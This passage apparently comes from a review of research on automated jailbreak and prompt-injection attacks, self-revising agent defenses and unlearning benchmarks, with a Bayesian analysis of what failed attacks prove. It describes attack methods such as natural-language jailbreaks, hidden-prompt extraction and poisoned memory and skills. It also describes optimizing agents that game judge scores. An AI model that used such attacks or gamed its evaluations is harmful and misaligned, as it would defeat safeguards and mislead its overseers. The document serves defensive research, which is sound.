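The score is less reliable when another model has to judge whether an attack worked. In *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 rewrites a program that generates plain-language jailbreak prompts. After each edit, a fixed evaluation program tries the prompts on the target models, and three language models from different companies judge the replies by majority vote. The system keeps the edit only if the score goes up.

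The first instructions for the judges came from StrongREJECT, a published scoring method. On three existing datasets, human labels confirmed only 66.5% of the replies that the judges marked as harmful. The judges tended to mark any reply that engaged with the topic as harmful, so an agent trying to raise the score could end up collecting replies that the judges had misclassified. New instructions raised the figure to 91.3% on existing datasets, but the judges may be wrong more often on replies found by an agent that keeps whatever scores well.

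Gautam and colleagues also measured how much the agent gained from being free to change the program, using GPT-4.1 as the target. The average success rate in the later part of the run was 46% when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add prompt templates, and 79% when it could change anything. In this test, changing the structure of the attack helped much more than tuning. On models that the agent had not attacked during development, the final prompts succeeded 17 percentage points more often than the strongest existing collection. The two full runs cost $116 and took about 15 hours.

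*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that aims to keep explanations as well as successful attacks. Its agents run on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and they attack the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which run on three other models. Before designing an attack, the loop must record why the attack should work, under what condition, and what evidence would disprove the explanation. An explanation enters the final collection only after at least three confirmations and one successful attack.

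The researchers then froze the collection and allowed one attempt on each new case. The attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the strongest competing search method. Part of this lead may come from the models, because the competing methods used Qwen 3.7 Max to look for attacks. The attacks published with the three benchmarks, which involve no search, averaged about 37% on the same cases. They did better than every competing search method, and slightly better than the new one on one of the benchmarks.

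Every ten rounds, a separate agent called the critic reviews the collection for weak explanations and signs of gaming. When Mao and colleagues removed the critic, the success rate during the search fell only from 74.00% to 72.46%, but the success rate on new cases fell by 17.78 points. The search success rate alone would not have shown how much the critic helped.

### Uneven results against prompt-injection defenses

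Coding assistants can also read a defense's code and identify the assumptions it relies on. This is closer to how a human attacker works than adjusting a search algorithm is. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, used assistants such as Claude Code this way against three defenses, including Data Sentinel and MELON. The assistants extracted hidden prompts from the code and wrote attacks in ordinary language, which raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%.

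Other automated attackers have had mixed results. *AutoDojo* tested an automated adaptive attack on ten prompt-injection defenses. With GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, five of the defenses had stopped nearly all of the fixed attacks. The adaptive attack got through all of these five except Progent. *APEX* (2026), which presents another defense, tried the same attack on agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where it did little better than the fixed attacks. The paper left it out of the reported stress tests because it put too little pressure on the defense, and noted that this setting needed other attack strategies. If the paper had included the result, readers might have credited the defense for stopping a weak attack.

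Using several different attackers reduces this risk. In Jain and colleagues' benchmark of contests between language models, three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker. The three together also had three times as many contests, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

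## AI agents that design defenses, and what a failed attack is worth

An agent that searches for attacks works toward a score that anyone can check by running the attack again. In 2026 several groups built agents that rewrite a defense whenever an attack succeeds. These agents' score is some measure of how rarely attacks succeed, and it can improve without the defense getting stronger.

### Two ways to lower an attack success rate

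Let V(d) be the success rate that the best possible attacker within the threat model would have against a defense d. Nobody can measure V(d) directly, so testers run some particular attacker A and measure

$$
M_A(d) \;=\; V(d) - G_A(d), \qquad G_A(d) \ge 0
$$

where the gap G stands for everything that A misses. An agent that searches for attacks tries to raise M, and because M never exceeds V, a higher M always reflects a real weakness. An agent that designs defenses tries to lower M. It can do this by reducing V or by widening the gap, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. A certified bound would be a sound score, but nobody has one for jailbreaks.

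The gap can be very large when A is a fixed list of attacks. In *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an attacking agent and a defending agent took turns, and the defender added rules to a filter after each successful jailbreak. At first the filter stopped none of the attacker's attempts, but it stopped 96% of a sample of published prompts. After four rounds it stopped 45% of the attacker's newest attempts and 99% of the published prompts. A defender scored only on the published prompts would have had almost no room to improve its score at the start, when every adapted attack was succeeding.

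The obvious remedy is to have an attacker write new attacks while the defenses are being designed. In *Evolution Under Fire*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They had GPT-5 rewrite an agent's harness, the program around a language model that decides what the model reads, which tools it can use and which actions go ahead. Two searches started from the same saved state, and each tried 128 more versions. One used only the benchmark's attacks, while the other also used new attacks that GPT-5 wrote against the strongest versions so far.

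The original harness let through 282 of 560 attacks. The search with an attacker produced a version that let through 17, and the best comparable version from the other search let through 146. A version counted as comparable if it was at least as useful as the winning version on three measures. The winner apparently came from the search with an attacker, so the comparison favors that search. With a looser requirement on usefulness, the search with an attacker found four versions that let through at most 32 attacks, and the other search found one. Wang and colleagues also ran a search in which fixed rules, rather than GPT-5, wrote the new attacks. It also produced a version that let through 17, though the agent was less useful. Much of the gain on this benchmark may therefore come simply from having more varied attacks.

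A defender that trains with an attacker learns to stop that attacker. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a new attacker on the released models of two earlier projects, each of which had trained a defender together with its own attacker. The new attacker succeeded more than 92% of the time against every model. DARWIN's own filter, trained against the new attacker, catches 95.0% of unsafe prompts on average across nine benchmarks. That figure doesn't measure how well the filter would stop an attacker that someone else designs against it.

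The score also has to include usefulness, because an agent that does nothing also resists attacks. When Wang and colleagues ran published defenses on their benchmark with GPT-4o mini, CaMeL and MELON let no attacks through, but of the 560 tasks under attack, CaMeL completed none and MELON completed 10. Many tasks in this benchmark require the agent to act on instructions in outside text, which CaMeL's design largely rules out. To preserve usefulness, Wang and colleagues discard any version of the harness that keeps less than 80% of the original's successes on any measure of usefulness.

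### Defenses that revise themselves

*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HARD, a system that maintains a written security policy for an AI agent to read and a set of rules that can block the agent's actions. In each round, HARD runs the agent on attack tasks and selects the runs that ended in harm or a failed task. A language model decides whether the policy or the rules should have prevented each failure, then rewrites that part with as few changes as possible.

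The table gives attack success rates on tasks that HARD had not seen while revising itself. The middle column shows the best of three human-written defenses.

| Attack | No defense | Best handcrafted defense | HARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request from the user, fixed | 66.3% | 36.1% | 12.1% |
| Instructions hidden in outside content, fixed | 20.5% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Poisoned memory, fixed | 63.9% | 36.5% | 13.9% |
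| Poisoned add-on skill, fixed | 60.5% | 39.5% | 7.4% |
| Harmful request, refined after each attempt | 36.1% | 30.1% | 26.5% |
| Harmful goal spread over several requests | 30.9% | 24.1% | 12.1% |

(The paper's text gives somewhat different figures for HARD against the four fixed attacks: 15.4%, 1.0%, 6.7% and 10.2%.)

HARD cut the success rate of fixed harmful requests by 82%, but it cut the success rate of an attacker who refined the request after each attempt by only 27%. The percentages for the refined attack are consistent with a test of 83 cases, which would mean HARD beat the best handcrafted defense by three cases. The refined attack also looks weak, because it succeeded against the undefended agent 36.1% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the fixed requests. An attacker who can adapt should do at least as well as one who can't, so unless the tasks in the two tests differed in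 difficulty, a better attacker would probably have got past HARD more often.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) changes the agent's instructions but not its program. After each task, a judge model checks the complete record for harm. If it finds any, a language model turns the failure into a general rule about what to look for and how to respond. For each new request, the system adds the three most relevant rules to the agent's instructions, along with the broader rules that cover them.

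With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent's model, the defense cut the success rate of prompt injections on AgentDojo from 49.0% to 0.42%. Le and colleagues also tested it against two published jailbreak programs that refine their prompts based on the agent's replies. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell from 98% to 17.8%, and X-Teaming's fell from 50% to 7.8%. The best of four other defenses left these rates at 79.7% and 35.2%. On a different agent, rules learned early kept helping against later attacks. X-Teaming succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defense, 13.4% when Le and colleagues stopped adding rules after the first 100 harmful requests, and 9.4% when the system kept learning.

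These attackers adapt their prompts, but they were not designed for this defense. Someone who knew how it works might look for requests that retrieve the wrong rules, or for harm that the judge doesn't recognize. The judge and the agent are the same model, so they are likely to make the same mistakes, and a harmful run that the judge misses never becomes a rule. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes the same limit in an earlier system, which used an outside classifier to find gaps in a filter and so never learned from attacks that both missed. Le and colleagues say that their defense may be less effective against attacks unlike those it has seen and should not be treated as a safety guarantee.

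RvB's headline figure of 90% comes from a second test, in which the defending agent patched ten known vulnerabilities in one web application. Huang and colleagues count a vulnerability as defended if the attack on it fails and the application still works. The second condition matters because agents in a comparison group without an opponent broke the service in up to 60% of cases, for example by deleting critical files. But a vulnerability can also count as defended because the attacker never learned to exploit it. The attacker had found seven working exploits by the end, and both agents ran on the same model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. The loop can also stop when the vulnerability count has not changed for three rounds, even if there are vulnerabilities the attacker has failed to find.

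### Automated search for unlearning methods

*EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) automates the design of unlearning methods. A small language model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, writes candidate training objectives as short Python functions. The system runs unlearning with each function, scores the result with equal weight on forgetting and usefulness, and asks the language model to improve the best functions. A run tries 65 functions in 10 to 20 hours on two graphics cards.

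On the WMDP biology questions, the best function reduced accuracy to 25%, the level of guessing, while accuracy on the general exam MMLU fell from 65% to 53%. The best human-designed objective with the same amount of forgetting left MMLU accuracy at 44%. The search found this function without human intervention, so agents can optimize the usual scores.

As with BLADE, however, those scores reward suppression. On TOFU, a model that never saw the deleted authors scores 0.61 and 0.85 on two measures of forgetting, where 1 is the maximum. The best function scored 1.00 and 0.99. A search that uses these scores will rank a model that avoids the right answers above one that never learned them.

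The search did not include a relearning attack, but Batorski and Swoboda ran one afterward on the WMDP model, training it on a fifth of the forget set for 1,000 steps. Two human-designed methods lost their effect quickly, while the new method held almost steady for about 800 steps. By the end, all three were at similar levels. The researchers conclude that their method makes the model forget more thoroughly, but a test that stopped at step 800 would have missed the collapse. Because the attack trained the model on material it was supposed to have forgotten, the result can't show whether the model remembered the answers or learned them again.

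Adding relearning to the score would mean testing each candidate objective against one attack. The search might then find an objective that resists only that attack, much as TAR learned to resist the fine-tuning runs it had simulated. Batorski and Swoboda warn that optimizing for benchmarks "can give misleading confidence" if the metrics miss real threats.

Earlier agents did much worse at this kind of research. *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the task from a 2023 competition on unlearning images, scored by forgetting quality and accuracy. The best run closed 11.8% of the gap between a simple baseline and the top human entry. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored far below the baseline because its method treated removing some data and keeping the rest as separate goals.

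### How far one failed attack should move belief

Suppose a defense comes with a definite claim, such as that no attack within its threat model succeeds, and call the defense sound if the claim is true. Let q be the probability that it is sound before a test, and let r be the probability that a certain attacker breaks it if it is unsound. A sound defense always survives, and an unsound one survives with probability 1 − r. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the defense is sound after one failed attack is

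$$
P(\text{sound} \mid \text{attack failed}) \;=\; \frac{q}{q + (1-q)(1-r)}
$$

The failure multiplies the odds of soundness by 1/(1 − r), so its value depends entirely on how good the attacker is.

| Chance that the attacker breaks an unsound defense (r) | Belief after one failure, starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1.2% | 12% | 55% |
| 95% | 17% | 69% | 95% |
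| 99% | 50% | 92% | 99% |

The 17% is the average success rate of two Claude models on the 51 real defenses in AutoAdvExBench. Using it as r assumes that all 51 defenses were breakable. If ten were sound, r would be 21%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 35% of the defenses it got running, but even with r at 35%, a failed attack would raise a 10% belief that a defense is sound only to 15%. A weak attacker's failure is therefore little evidence that a defense is sound. These results date from early 2025, and today's agents would do better.

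The starting belief of 10% is also an assumption, and it may be too high for a typical new defense, since the large retests of 2020 and 2025 found serious weaknesses in every defense they covered. To go from 10% to 95% after a single failed attack, a tester would need an attacker with an r of 99.4%.

The formula doesn't work for an attacker that helped design the defense. If a loop keeps revising a defense until its own attacker fails, that attacker will fail on the finished version whether or not the defense is sound. The attacker's r is therefore close to zero, and its failure barely changes q. The final test needs an attacker that the designers did not optimize against.

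### Repeated failures by the same agent

If attempts were independent, the formula for k failures would use (1 − r)ᵏ in place of 1 − r. Sixteen failures by an attacker with an r of 17% would then be about as strong evidence as one failure by an attacker with an r of 95%. But sixteen runs of one agent share the same model, attack library and tendencies, so an agent that misses a flaw once is likely to miss it again.

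To make this precise, let R be the agent's chance of breaking a particular unsound defense in one attempt. R varies between defenses and has an average of r. The chance that k attempts all fail on a randomly chosen unsound defense is

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[(1-R)^k\big] \;\ge\; (1-r)^k
$$

so treating the attempts as independent makes the failures look more informative than they are. Suppose that 70% of unsound defenses have flaws this agent never finds, and that it breaks each of the others in 57% of attempts. The average is still 17%. However many times the agent fails, a belief that started at 10% can never rise above 14%, because more attempts do nothing about the flaws it can't see.

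Adding agents from other companies helps only if they miss different things. The two best agents in *Claudini* settled on the same idea, which the researchers suspect is a local optimum. Automated defenses also seem to share weaknesses. Of 82 attacks that Wang and colleagues evolved against particular harnesses, 43 also worked on all four other harnesses tested.

Jain and colleagues found more winning inputs by pooling three attacking models, but this is weak evidence that the models have different blind spots. Only exact duplicates counted as the same input, and no two wins against the same defender used identical text, so the combined count was just the total number of wins. The results by scenario are more relevant. In six of the 21 scenarios, no attacker beat any defender in 45 contests. The defenders may handle those tasks well, or all three attackers may have overlooked the same weakness.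 Jain and colleagues also note that the attacking models sometimes refuse to write an attack, while human testers can pursue strategies that the models have learned to refuse. Models with similar safety training may therefore leave the same attacks untried.

### Calibrating the attacker

Testers can estimate r by running an agent on defenses that people have already broken, with the same budget as in the real test. All of these defenses are unsound, so the share the agent breaks estimates r. The agent should not have seen the published attacks, or the test will partly measure its memory. Testers can also plant a known weakness in the defense under test, as Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues did with Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

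There are too few broken defenses to show that an agent has a very high r, the probability that it breaks a defense that can be broken. If an agent broke all 75 defenses in AutoAdvExBench, the rule of three would put its r at 96% or more with 95% confidence. At an r of 96%, its failure to break a new defense would raise a 10% belief that the defense can't be broken to about 74%. To show that r is at least 99.4%, the agent would have to break about 500 defenses without a miss.

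New kinds of flaws are a harder problem because a collection of broken defenses contains only known flaws. In 2017, a tester could have calibrated a multi-step gradient attack on ordinary classifiers and measured an r close to 100%. The same attack would have failed on the rounding defenses of 2018, even though they were just as unsound.

Suppose one in five unsound defenses has a new kind of flaw, and an agent breaks only 10% of those but 99% of the ones with familiar flaws. Its overall r is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.10, or about 81%. A failed attack raises a 10% belief that a defense is sound to 37%. Someone who had measured r only on familiar flaws would raise it to 92%.

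Nobody can measure the success rate on unknown flaws directly, but testers can withhold a known idea from an agent and see whether it finds the idea again. The Claudini experiment with a reduced library came close to this test, and the agents did far worse in it. An r measured with a full library of human ideas may therefore be a poor estimate of the success rate on flaws that require a new idea.

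### Survival as a minimum bar

Panfilov and colleagues argue in *Claudini* that every new defense should have to withstand attacks from research agents. If it can't, they write, "its robustness claims are not credible". They call this a minimum, so a defense that passes may still be unsound.

The case for the proposal rests largely on how much less time attacks now take. In 2020 a thorough attack could take an expert weeks, while an agent can now run a hundred experiments in a day or two. A reviewer could ask for the log of such a run. A run like this would probably have exposed the weakness in a defense like Sabre, which a one-line change was enough to break. The evidence so far is strongest for attackers who can read a model's weights and search for token strings. Attacking filters and whole agent systems requires other kinds of attack loops, which have had more mixed results.

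Designers could also run the standard agent themselves and revise their defense until the agent fails, which would defeat the purpose of the bar. The test would stay useful only if reviewers used newer agents, or ones that the designers could not try in advance.

Others have reasons to expect less from automation. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, reports that most work on defenses for AI agents uses only fixed attacks, and that other researchers commonly undermine new machine learning defenses soon after release. Design loops can now produce dozens of candidates in a day, while the number of people able to test them independently grows slowly. Faster design also makes survival less convincing if it lowers the proportion of sound defenses. By the formula, if 1,000 automatically designed defenses included ten sound ones, about 60 would survive an attacker with an r of 95%, and only one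 in six survivors would be sound. If 100 of the 1,000 were sound, 69% of survivors would be.

Several agents may also fail to break the same defense because they all lack the same idea. In the retest by Nasr and colleagues, people broke scenarios that the automated search did not, which gives this worry some support, though the people had far more attempts.

Both sides agree that a defense should lose credibility when an agent breaks it, but they disagree about how much it should gain when agents fail to break it. The skeptics have the stronger argument here until someone measures r for those agents, including on ideas withheld from them.

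A follow-up study could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers would register 100 defenses that the agents had failed to break, offer prizes for breaking them, and count how many were broken by people or later agents over the next two years. If 50 were broken, the agents' failures would have been poor evidence that a defense was sound. If only five were broken despite serious attempts, the minimum bar would deserve considerable trust, although some of the other 95 might still be unsound.

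A quicker experiment would measure how often agents miss the same broken defenses. If two agents each miss 10% of a set of broken defenses and their failures are independent, their misses should overlap on about 1% of the set. If they overlap on nearly 10%, the second agent adds almost nothing.
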